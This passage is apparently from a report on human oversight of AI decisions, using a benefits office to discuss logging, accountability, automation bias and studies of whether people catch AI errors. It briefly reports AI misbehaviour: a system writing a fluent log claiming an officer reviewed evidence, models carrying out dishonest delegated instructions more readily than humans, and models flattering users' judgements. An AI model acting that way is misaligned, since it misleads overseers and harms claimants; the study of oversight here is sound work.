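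The third entry does the most to replace source memory, and an office can't recover it later. Software can save the rest of the history automatically. HaLLMark, a tool Zindulka and colleagues mention, records a writer's prompts and the AI's contributions as the writer works. But only the officer can supply their own view and reason. If that takes 30 seconds a claim, it adds more than eight hours to 1,000 claims, and hurried officers may start pasting the same sentence for every claim. An office might therefore require these two entries only for denials and a random sample of other claims.

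The AI system can't reliably write this log, because it has no access to what the officer thought. If the officer clicks "deny" after ten seconds, the system may still produce a fluent note that the officer reviewed the evidence and agreed. And if its recommendation didn't take the specialist's letter into account, its log will probably omit the letter too.

Summarising an officer's own notes is risky too. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) found that when language models compress information into shorter memories, those memories can keep the content of a claim but lose the stance someone took on it. An officer might write, "The employer says he was offered desk work, but I doubt it." A summary that reads "Employer offered desk work" leaves out the doubt and presents the employer's claim as fact. The choice-blindness experiments suggest that the officer might not notice the change, and might defend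 the denial at an appeal by citing an offer they had doubted.

An AI system can still help officers search the log, for example to find every claim they denied because of a gap in the medical evidence. The office should keep the original entries, and officers should read those before answering a claimant.

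## Can the person answer for the decision?

A good log lets a reviewer reconstruct why the office denied the back-injury claim, but the claimant may still have nobody to ask about it. Accountability for a decision has three parts: the office can trace the decision to a person, that person can explain it, and consequences follow if it was wrong. Any of these can exist without the others. A signature makes a denial traceable even if the officer who signed can't explain it, and an officer can fully explain a wrong denial while the claimant remains unpaid.

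An office can check all three on a random sample of closed claims.

| Part | What the office checks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Whether it can name someone who had the power to change the decision, and whether that person agrees | The manager names the officer, and the officer thought the system had already decided |
| Explanation | Whether that person can give the claimant the real grounds and answer follow-up questions | The officer reads out the AI system's summary and can't add to it |
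| Consequences | What changed for the claimant, the staff and the system after somebody found the decision wrong | The office repays the claimant, and the system goes on missing scanned letters |

Suppose the office samples 100 denials and finds a signature on every one, but the officers who signed 35 of them had no practical way to change the outcome. Then only 65 percent of the denials are traceable to someone who could have decided otherwise.

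The explanation part is also called answerability, which means being both able and obliged to explain and justify a decision to the people it affects. The office can easily check the obligation by having somebody request an explanation as a claimant would, then recording whether a person who knows the claim replies and how long the reply takes. Testing whether that person is able to explain and justify the decision takes more work.

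### An explanation audit

An explanation audit compares the reasons an officer gives for a decision with the log of what the AI system displayed. The auditor picks closed claims at random, including uncontested ones, and asks the officer to explain each decision. The auditor opens the log only after hearing the explanation. The log has to include the officer's own view from before the recommendation appeared.

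Suppose officers give 120 reasons for 50 denials. The auditor finds 30 of them in the officers' earlier notes, 72 only in the AI system's output, and 18 in neither.

The 72 reasons that came from the system aren't necessarily bad, because an officer may read an argument, check it and rightly adopt it. The auditor can test whether this happened by asking the officer which document supports the reason and what evidence would have defeated it. If officers can answer these questions for 50 of the 72, they can justify those 50 even though the AI system supplied them, and they are only repeating what they read in the other 22. The 18 reasons in neither place are harder to interpret. Officers may have had them in mind without writing them down, or may have made them up during the interview.

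The auditor should also ask directly whether the AI system suggested a reason, since the experts in the coin-flip trial rarely mentioned the agent unprompted. As with the memory tests, a stated reason can match the log without having caused the decision, so the audit can only identify explanations that conflict with the record or that the officer can't defend.

### Who answers for a 30-second denial?

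Suppose the AI system misses the specialist's letter, the officer approves the denial after 30 seconds, and the warehouse worker loses their income. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about who should answer for a decision like this, and some doubt that anyone can fairly be held responsible.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that people are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between suitable alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operator answers for normal use and the manufacturer answers for defects. But a machine that keeps learning while in use can behave in ways that neither could have predicted. One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that adapts to traffic in a building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. A responsibility gap exists if nobody had enough control to be responsible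 for the outcome.

Matthias considers having a person check the output of a program that diagnoses lung cancer in areas without a specialist. He rejects this as self-defeating, because nobody would need the program if an expert could check every diagnosis. The benefits office does have someone to check, so whether it has a responsibility gap depends on what that person could do. The officer had control in Matthias's sense if they had time to open the letter, but not if they had 30 seconds and a summary that left the letter out.

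Even then, somebody else may be responsible. The engineers couldn't have predicted this particular mistake, but they may have known that the system misses some scanned letters, and a manager may have chosen to use it anyway. Matthias doesn't accept this statistical knowledge as enough, because it doesn't guarantee against any particular error. That seems too strict, since employers and insurers routinely take responsibility for risks they know only as rates. His argument is more convincing for types of error that nobody could have foreseen.

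*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) raises nearly the opposite worry, that people will blame someone who barely controlled what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators relied on a misleading reading from another tank and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored recurring problems with clogged filters. After Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, American news coverage likewise concentrated on the pilots. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected.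 Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced them on that plane.

Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes in both cases, but objects to treating those mistakes as the whole explanation. Not every complex system produces a moral crumple zone. When the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and investigators had already spent months on the causes before the story became public.

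The benefits officer could easily become a moral crumple zone, absorbing blame that belongs to others, because their name is on the letter and the log records that they spent 30 seconds on the claim. But 1,000 claims take a little over eight hours at that pace, and would take 250 hours at 15 minutes each. If the office allowed one day for all 1,000, it effectively set the 30-second pace. To check for misplaced blame, an auditor can compare who could have prevented each error with who suffered the consequences. Suppose missed scans cause 20 wrongful denials. If the office reprimands officers over 15 of them and never changes the software or the schedule, it is probably blaming the wrong people.

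### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions intended to prevent both problems. The paper is mainly about weapons, but the conditions are meant to apply more widely.

Their tracking condition requires a decision-making system, including its people and procedures as well as its software, to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The system's answer has to change when the relevant facts change, so a right answer alone doesn't meet the condition. They give the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the background. It did well on its test pictures but would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

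An office can test tracking by adding a decisive letter to a closed claim and running the claim through the whole workflow again. If the software ignores the letter and the officer approves the denial in 30 seconds, the workflow fails the test. It may still respond to a manager's wish to close claims quickly, so the office has to decide whose reasons count before it runs the test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals.

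Their tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The same person has to understand all of this. If the engineers know about the scanning problem but assume that officers will catch the errors, while the officers accept responsibility but overestimate the system, nobody meets the condition. An auditor can check by asking everyone involved which claims the system gets wrong and who would have to answer for a wrongful denial, then looking for someone who answers both questions correctly.

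A person can also be responsible because of an earlier choice, as when a driver gets drunk and later causes an accident. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that operators should check in advance whether a system will let them do their duty, and that designers should make that check possible. On this view, an officer who accepts a 30-second schedule without question shares some responsibility for what follows. If the officer warned the manager that nobody could read a file in that time, the manager bears most of the responsibility.

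### Are ordinary rules enough?

Some would reply that existing rules on negligence and supervision already cover most of these cases. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) summarises the test that American and German law generally apply to doctors. The patient has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. The standard is what a competent doctor would have done in the circumstances, with the knowledge and resources available.

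A similar test works fairly well for the 30-second denial. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes people who follow a system without consulting readily accessible evidence against it from people who follow it despite knowing of such evidence. It suggests the first group may well be negligent. If the specialist's letter was one click away, an officer who had time to open it but didn't looks negligent. If the schedule left no time, the fault lies with whoever set the schedule. Neither conclusion requires a theory of machine learning, because skipping a document and overloading staff are familiar failings.

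The reply is less convincing about explanation. Negligence rules mostly determine who pays after something goes wrong, but the claimant also needs to know why the office stopped their payments. And giving people a duty doesn't make them able to perform it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make this point about military commanders, who would have to judge an autonomous weapon's accuracy, its software's resistance to tampering and its operators' training before every deployment.

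A true responsibility gap is probably rare in the benefits office. More likely, several people could have prevented the error and the office holds the wrong one responsible.

### Explaining decisions that someone else made

An officer who can override the AI system has at least some authority. The bank staff interviewed for *From Tool to Agent* had very little. The study compared 16 US workers: six doctors, five people in finance and five whose work was scheduled or guided by software. The doctors used AI systems as assistants and made the final call. In the banks, automated underwriting software approved or denied loans, and staff had to tell customers the outcome.

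One banker pointed out that customers ask the person in front of them, not the system, why they were turned down. A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, one approved and the other denied, and could only apologize to the second. Two branch managers had seen the software deny people whose bankruptcies followed a medical emergency or a natural disaster, but had few ways to record the circumstances or change the result. The study calls such a worker an "explainer-of-record" and the underlying problem "accountability-authority asymmetry", because workers remain accountable for outcomes they no longer control.

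The recruiters and managers in the study could go against the software's recommendation, but they had to justify doing so, as did the call screeners in Allegheny County.

Each role in the study came mostly from one kind of workplace, so some of the differences may reflect banking or medicine rather than who had authority. The researchers also didn't interview any customers. Still, it is easy to measure how often people have to explain decisions they couldn't change. If software automatically denies 300 of 1,000 claims and officers only phone the claimants, that share is 30 percent of all claims. Bank staff wanted to know which factors led to a denial and what would change the outcome. That would help them advise customers, but they would still need the power to correct a decision they could see was wrong.

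### How jurors judge people who disagree with AI

People who have authority may be afraid to use it if others will judge them more harshly for disagreeing with an AI system. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors and read about radiologists being sued for missing an abnormality. The researchers varied what they told participants about AI.

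In a case about a missed brain bleed, 56 percent of participants sided with the patient when the description didn't mention AI. When an AI system had missed the bleed too, 50 percent did. When the AI system had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, the figure rose to nearly 75 percent. Telling participants about the system's error rate helped the radiologist. When both had missed the bleed, only a third sided with the patient after learning how often the system wrongly gives the all-clear.

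Some of the extra blame is reasonable, since a radiologist who receives a warning has more reason to look again. But the jurors knew this warning was correct. Radiologists also see false alarms, and nobody sues over one that was rightly dismissed. A radiologist who wants to avoid blame therefore has an incentive to follow the AI system even when they think it is wrong, and patients then undergo unnecessary tests.

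How the checking was done also influences mock jurors. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with 282 people in which the radiologist always missed a bleed that the AI system had flagged. Nearly 75 percent thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, with the flag already visible. The figure was 53 percent when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the flag. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, so the second reading made the radiologist easier to defend but didn't improve the diagnosis. AJMC (2026) notes that a hypothetical case can't predict real verdicts.

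Tacconelli and colleagues found a related effect among 2,808 people in the United States and Germany, including 248 German doctors. Participants read about a doctor who chose either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy after an AI system recommended one of the two. The cancer patient was later harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The American averages are easiest to interpret when grouped by the dose the patient received.

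| Dose the doctor gave | The AI system had recommended it | The AI system had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

For the same dose and the same harm, a doctor who had the AI system's support scored about 0.4 points higher. The difference is modest, and it was less consistent in the German samples. But if reviewers at a benefits office react similarly, an officer who wrongly denies a claim will get into less trouble when the AI system recommended the denial. The office can test this by showing reviewers identical mistakes and randomly varying whether the officer had followed the system.

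### Does accountability make people check?

Making people more accountable may not improve their checking if fear of blame can push them towards the AI system's answer. Experiments on automation bias have tested this with simulated flights.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes how often people make mistakes in such a task. Eighty students tracked a target, watched gauges and responded to events, and half had an automated aid that told them what to do. Those with the aid knew that it sometimes failed and that the gauges were always right. Of six events that the aid failed to announce, they missed an average of 2.4, compared with 0.2 for students working without it. The aid gave a wrong instruction on six other events, and students followed it an average of 3.9 times.

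In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some students that they would have to justify their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Wilkins's thesis on accountability and automation lists this among several studies in which accountability improved performance. What people are accountable for seems to matter, so an office that asks officers to justify only how many claims they close has little reason to expect better checking.

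The result did not carry over to professionals. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator, holding them accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance did make fewer errors, but more careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way. Pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's request for justification may add little. The same could be true of experienced benefits officers. An office can find out by telling a randomly chosen half of its officers that they will have to explain a sample of their decisions. It can then compare how many seeded errors the two halves catch and how many correct recommendations they override.

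### Delegation and dishonesty

People who instruct an AI system also have to answer for what it does, but delegating may make it easier for them to avoid feeling responsible. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes experiments in which people earned more money for reporting higher die rolls. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95 percent were honest. When they could delegate the reporting to a machine by setting a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, only 12 to 16 percent asked for full honesty. People cheated less when they had to give the machine explicit rules instead.

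A vague goal apparently lets people profit from a lie without telling it or explicitly asking for it. This also applies to delegating to humans, because people did not consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked human assistants to. But the AI models were much more likely than the human assistants to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Misreporting a die roll for a small payment is also very different from denying someone income.

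For a benefits office, the finding is most relevant to managers. A manager who would never tell an officer to ignore medical evidence might still configure an AI system to "prioritise claims suitable for closure". If the system then overlooks evidence, auditors who start from the officer's signature will miss the manager's part in it. The office should log who set the system's objective and ask that person to explain it, as it asks officers to explain denials.

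### The people around the system

All the measures above assess a particular person. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that the quality of oversight depends less on the professional and the AI system than on the professional's relationships with other people, particularly colleagues, the system's developers and those affected by the decisions. Professionals develop their expertise by working with others, so their ability to oversee an AI system depends on those others too.

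An AI system can weaken these relationships. An officer who sees a confident recommendation may not ask a colleague about an unusual claim, even though the colleague might have disagreed. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49 percent more often than humans did.

Banks's account is theoretical, but an office could test part of it. It could give officers similar test claims with planted errors and randomly choose the claims on which they may consult a colleague. Suppose officers catch 40 percent of the errors alone and 65 percent when they can ask someone. An officer's score then depends heavily on whether anybody was available to ask, and comparing an officer in a close team with one who works alone from home would be unfair. The office could also measure the relationships themselves, for example by recording how many days developers take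 to respond to an officer's report of a missed scan, or what share of claimants reach someone who can change the decision.

Measuring only the group would instead create what Elish refers to as the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a failure that nobody in particular has to answer for it. A claimant needs a particular person to question, so the office could assign each claim to a named officer who must explain the decision and can reopen it. It could also hold the managers who set the schedule and chose the software responsible for the team's error rate.

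## Do human overseers catch AI errors, and are decisions better for it?

Holding managers responsible for a team's error rate makes sense only if officers can change that rate by checking the AI's recommendations. Officers lower the error rate when they override wrong recommendations and raise it when they override right ones. These effects can cancel out, even if the officers are good at telling wrong recommendations from right ones.

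### A skilled officer who changes nothing

Suppose the AI system is wrong on 100 of 1,000 claims, and the officer overrides 60 recommendations, half of them rightly.

| | Officer overrides | Officer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 wrong recommendations | 30 | 70 |
| 900 right recommendations | 30 | 870 |

The hit rate is 30 out of 100, or 30 percent. The false-alarm rate is 30 out of 900, or 3.3 percent. Psychologists combine the two into a single measure of skill, d-prime, which comes from signal detection theory, the study of how people pick out a signal from noise:

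d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50 percent becomes 0, 30 percent becomes −0.52 and 3.3 percent becomes −1.83. The officer's d-prime is therefore −0.52 + 1.83, or about 1.3. An officer who overrode claims at random would have equal hit and false-alarm rates, and so a d-prime of 0.

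One way to picture this is that every recommendation causes the officer some doubt, and the officer overrides it when the doubt passes a threshold. Wrong recommendations cause more doubt on average than right ones, and d-prime measures the size of that difference.

This officer is better than chance at spotting errors. Sixty random overrides would correct about 6 errors and add about 54, cutting accuracy from 90 percent to about 85 percent. The officer's 60 overrides correct 30 errors and add 30, so accuracy stays at 90 percent. Because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones nine to one, even a low false-alarm rate adds many errors. When a decision has only two possible outcomes, overriding improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right.

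This gets harder as the AI system improves. The table shows what happens if the officer's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same.

| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Errors corrected | Errors added | Accuracy of the AI system alone | Accuracy with the officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 90 | 23 | 70% | 76.7% |
| 100 | 30 | 30 | 90% | 90% |
| 20 | 6 | 33 | 98% | 95.3% |

A sensible officer would override less often as the system improved, but that helps only a little. If the doubts follow bell curves and the system is wrong on 100 claims, the best this officer could do is override about 24 recommendations, correcting 15 errors and adding 9. That would raise accuracy from 90 to 90.6 percent. To do much better, the officer needs a higher d-prime, which usually means better evidence, such as the specialist's letter that the summary left out.

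Accuracy also gives every error equal weight, which an office may not want. If the 30 corrected errors were wrongful denials and the 30 new ones were wrongful grants, 30 families kept their income and the office paid 30 claims it shouldn't have. Many people would consider that an improvement.

An office would struggle to tell whether an officer's overrides make decisions slightly better or slightly worse. If 30 of 60 overrides turn out to be right, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 37 to 63 percent, which is consistent with either.

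### What would count as success?

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to mitigate its risks. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Oversight can do this in three increasingly demanding ways. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person finds bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

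Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, suggest two possible standards. Oversight could count as successful if the person and the AI system together beat the AI system alone, or if they do no worse than the person alone. If officers working alone would decide 85 percent of claims correctly, the workflow in the example meets the second standard, because it reaches 90 percent. It fails the first because it doesn't beat the AI system alone, so the office didn't need the officers' review for accuracy.

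### Programmers and silent defects

Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment to measure how often programmers catch errors that nothing on the screen flags. Each of the 36 participants used an AI agent to write six short Python functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, was wrong and visibly failed an automatic check in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning it was wrong but passed the check. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functionality.

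One silent defect was in a program that added up a member's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal the mistake. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

The programmers fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. The researchers traced where the other 43 attempts went wrong.

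| What happened | Silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Few people skipped checking altogether. The most common failure was a check that could not have revealed the problem, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. Similarly, a benefits officer who rereads the AI system's summary will not find the letter it left out.

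Participants' confidence was almost useless as a warning. In 34 of the 43 failures (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when the researchers compared ratings from the same person. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. A manager can't use these ratings to compare officers, because some people simply give higher ratings than others.

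Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Anyone who caught a defect also had to repair it, which probably explains part of the difference, so time spent is a weaker measure of oversight than these figures suggest. Participants who caught the defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62 percent against 43), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Employers who judge effort by keystrokes might therefore reward the wrong people.

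Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17 percent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This fits the arithmetic above, since d-prime depends on knowing the subject well enough to recognise a wrong answer.

Participants also wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that measured heart activity and breathing. Neither gave a reliable sign of good oversight. Among the 16 people who caught one defect and missed another, gaze settled on more points per minute when they caught the defect, the opposite of what the data first seemed to show. The heart and breathing measures didn't distinguish success from failure, and mostly showed people relaxing as the session went on. Employers will learn more about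 whether staff are checking properly by planting errors than by tracking their gaze.

After three tasks the researchers showed participants their results, and the share of silent defects participants fixed rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second. Their checks were better aimed and they understood the results better, though they didn't check more often. They may have improved partly because they had become suspicious. One participant concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". The effect of seeing the agent fail may also be brief. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is only weak evidence. If the effect does fade this quickly, it would do little to help an officer who sees dozens of sound recommendations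 between errors.

The 39 percent figure is specific to these defects. Programmers fixed 75 percent of the silent defects in the billing task and 8 percent in another task. The figure also measures only how often programmers fixed defects, not how often they broke correct code.

### Doctors and a failing AI system

Schlicker and colleagues tested whether doctors would notice an AI system gradually failing. They asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the system's help. The researchers call all 48 physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. Participants learned beforehand that the system had been 96 percent accurate in validation. In the experiment, it was 90 percent accurate on the first ten recordings, 60 percent on the next ten, 50 percent on the third ten, and zero on the last ten.

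The doctors' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. In the first block they were less accurate than the AI system would have been alone, because they overrode some of its correct answers. In the later blocks they corrected some of its errors and were more accurate than the system, but less accurate than doctors working without it.

The last block gives an unusually clear measure of how often doctors caught the system's errors, because every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers. A doctor was therefore right exactly when they went against the system, which happened 58 percent of the time. A doctor who noticed that the system was always wrong could have scored 100 percent by always choosing the other answer.

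Most participants did not report that the system had become less reliable. After the experiment, 6 of the 48 mentioned it unprompted, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. In the last block, the researchers had even combined sound and picture from different recordings as an extra sign that something was badly wrong. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

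Half of the participants had to give their own classification before they saw the AI system's. This showed no sign of helping, though the researchers had expected it to. In the last block, this group scored 52 percent, while those who saw the recommendation first scored 65 percent. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, that gap alone could be due to chance (95 percent confidence interval roughly −2 to 27 points). The unaided first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so people fairly often gave the right answer first and then changed it.

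Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the doctors' confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the system. This would be reasonable when disagreeing with a system that is supposedly 96 percent accurate, especially as the published procedure includes no feedback on who was right. An officer whose manager has praised a new system's accuracy may react the same way when it breaks.

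The experiment had no patients to examine or histories to read, and the system's collapse was much faster and more complete than most real failures. A hospital might also notice from its overall figures that an AI system had suddenly started to call half of its healthy patients abnormal, a trend that is hard to spot for someone who sees one case at a time. Gaube and colleagues would call this kind of monitoring systemic oversight, in which people such as developers look at results across many cases. They distinguish it from real-time oversight of single outputs and from compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts.

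### People and AI systems together

Green (2022) reviewed policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the required checking.

The broadest evidence on results comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. According to the summary in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, people and AI systems together did worse on average than whichever was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The shortfall was larger in decision-making tasks. But people with AI did better than people without it in 85 percent of the studies, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations.

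If scores follow a bell curve, the average person working with AI would rank at about the 74th percentile of people working alone. The average combination would rank at about the 41st percentile of results from the person or the AI system alone, whichever was better. So AI usually helps people, but in many of these experiments either the person or the AI system would have done better alone than the two did together.

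These averages may be too pessimistic. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reexamined the papers in the meta-analysis and found that most of the experiments gave participants no feedback on outcomes, and that those that did had somewhat better joint results. Explanations from the AI system were associated with better joint results when people also got feedback, and with worse ones when they didn't. Other differences between the studies could explain these patterns. A separate meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, described in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, also found that teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI system alone less often than expected.

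### Judges who overrode an algorithm

Experiments can't show what happens when professionals with real authority override an algorithm for years. The most informative study of this is probably *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which examines bail decisions in a large American city. Judges there can lawfully detain defendants before trial only because of the risk that they will fail to appear in court or be arrested again. The judges see a recommendation to release or detain, along with a risk score that adds up points for things like age and previous convictions. They overrode 18 percent of the recommendations, including more than half of the recommendations to detain.

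Comparing judges fairly with an algorithm is difficult because a lenient judge releases more people and so will see more misconduct, even if they are excellent at judging risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the city had instead released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores.

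The other difficulty is that nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. An office has the same problem with denials that nobody appeals. Without further assumptions, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent. But the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use defendants released by lenient judges to estimate what those detained by strict judges would have done.

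Judges' discretion raised misconduct by an estimated 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent, compared with following the algorithm at the same release rates. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of all judges would have done no worse by choosing their overrides at random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so their override rates would not have identified them. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money when setting bail, while the other judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent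 crime while on release. They then detained more low-risk people, with no detectable benefit.

These judges had little chance to gather information themselves. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. A benefits officer who can call the claimant may do better. The law also gave the judges a single, measurable aim. Where officials also consider hardship or dignity, an override that looks like an error in the statistics may have been made for a good reason.

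### Harsh marks and biased advice

An average hit rate can hide differences in how readily people catch different kinds of error. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10 and asked what mark it deserved. The page stated which of the five answers were correct. For some teachers, the exercise had four correct answers and deserved 8, so the 5 was too harsh; for others, it had one correct answer and deserved 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The researchers also randomly assigned teachers to be told that the mark came from a colleague or that it came from an AI system.

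When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.39 points away from the fair mark on average, while those who thought it came from an AI system ended up 1.59 points away. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the estimated gap was 0.30 points, or 22 percent. When the mark was too lenient, its supposed source made no clear difference. So the teachers were more willing to accept an unfairly harsh mark from AI than from a colleague, but they did not defer to AI in general.

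Both groups left much of the error uncorrected, even though they were almost given the answer. This failure matters more than the label. Teachers may have had reasons for not giving exactly 8, but the results held up when the researchers allowed a margin of one point.

The paper's explanation is less convincing than its main result. It attributes most of the effect to teachers seeing the AI system as more competent, yet it also reports that they rated the AI system as less able than the human colleague in both scenarios. The teachers also gave these ratings after marking, so they may have been justifying what they had just done. If the main result carries over to benefits decisions, officers might more readily let a harsh denial stand when it comes from an AI system, which is the error that hurts claimants most.

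Overseers are also supposed to prevent discrimination. In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do, with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Participants chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and participants earned more if they chose well.

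A third of the participants decided alone, a third had advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" system that used both. The generic system strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants with AI advice which system they had, and warned those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

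The warning didn't make people more careful. They were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. Without AI, participants slightly favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The fair system did not remove the nationality bias, because people still chose according to their own preferences.

Even when the system clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55 percent of the time. But a small push in the same direction on every decision is enough to produce discrimination, and nobody would see it by looking at a single decision. An office might therefore mistake the low figure for proof of independent judgement. In interviews, participants also said they would put their company's interests before their own view of what was fair. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding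 the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concluded that organisations need to monitor overall outcomes as well as rely on individual overseers.

### Where the combination worked

Breast cancer screening in Sweden is the best-known success. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, radiologists working with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists working without it. The AI group had no more false alarms and 12 percent fewer cancers that turned up between screenings, though the latter difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

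The trial's results differ from those of the more negative studies partly because it compared radiologists using AI with radiologists not using it, and most experiments find a benefit in that comparison. It had no group in which the AI system decided alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the system's judgement.

The trial also divided the work differently, with the AI system helping decide how much human attention each mammogram got. One radiologist read most of them, and two read those with the highest risk. The radiologists were doing their normal job and had the full image in front of them, whereas a benefits officer who sees only a summary has much less to go on. But the trial didn't test what would happen if the system broke down, and the heart-sound experiment suggests that success under normal conditions may be weak evidence about that.

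A smaller study, *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, did compare all three arrangements. In it, 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions in 504 videos from real colonoscopies, with and without AI. Correct advice influenced them considerably more than incorrect advice did (odds ratios of 3.48 and 1.85), and the endoscopists with AI outperformed both the endoscopists alone and the AI alone. They seem to have weighed their own reliability against the system's in each case. That requires knowing roughly when each is likely to be wrong, and the doctors listening to heart sounds had no good way to find that out.

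### When the AI system is the better judge

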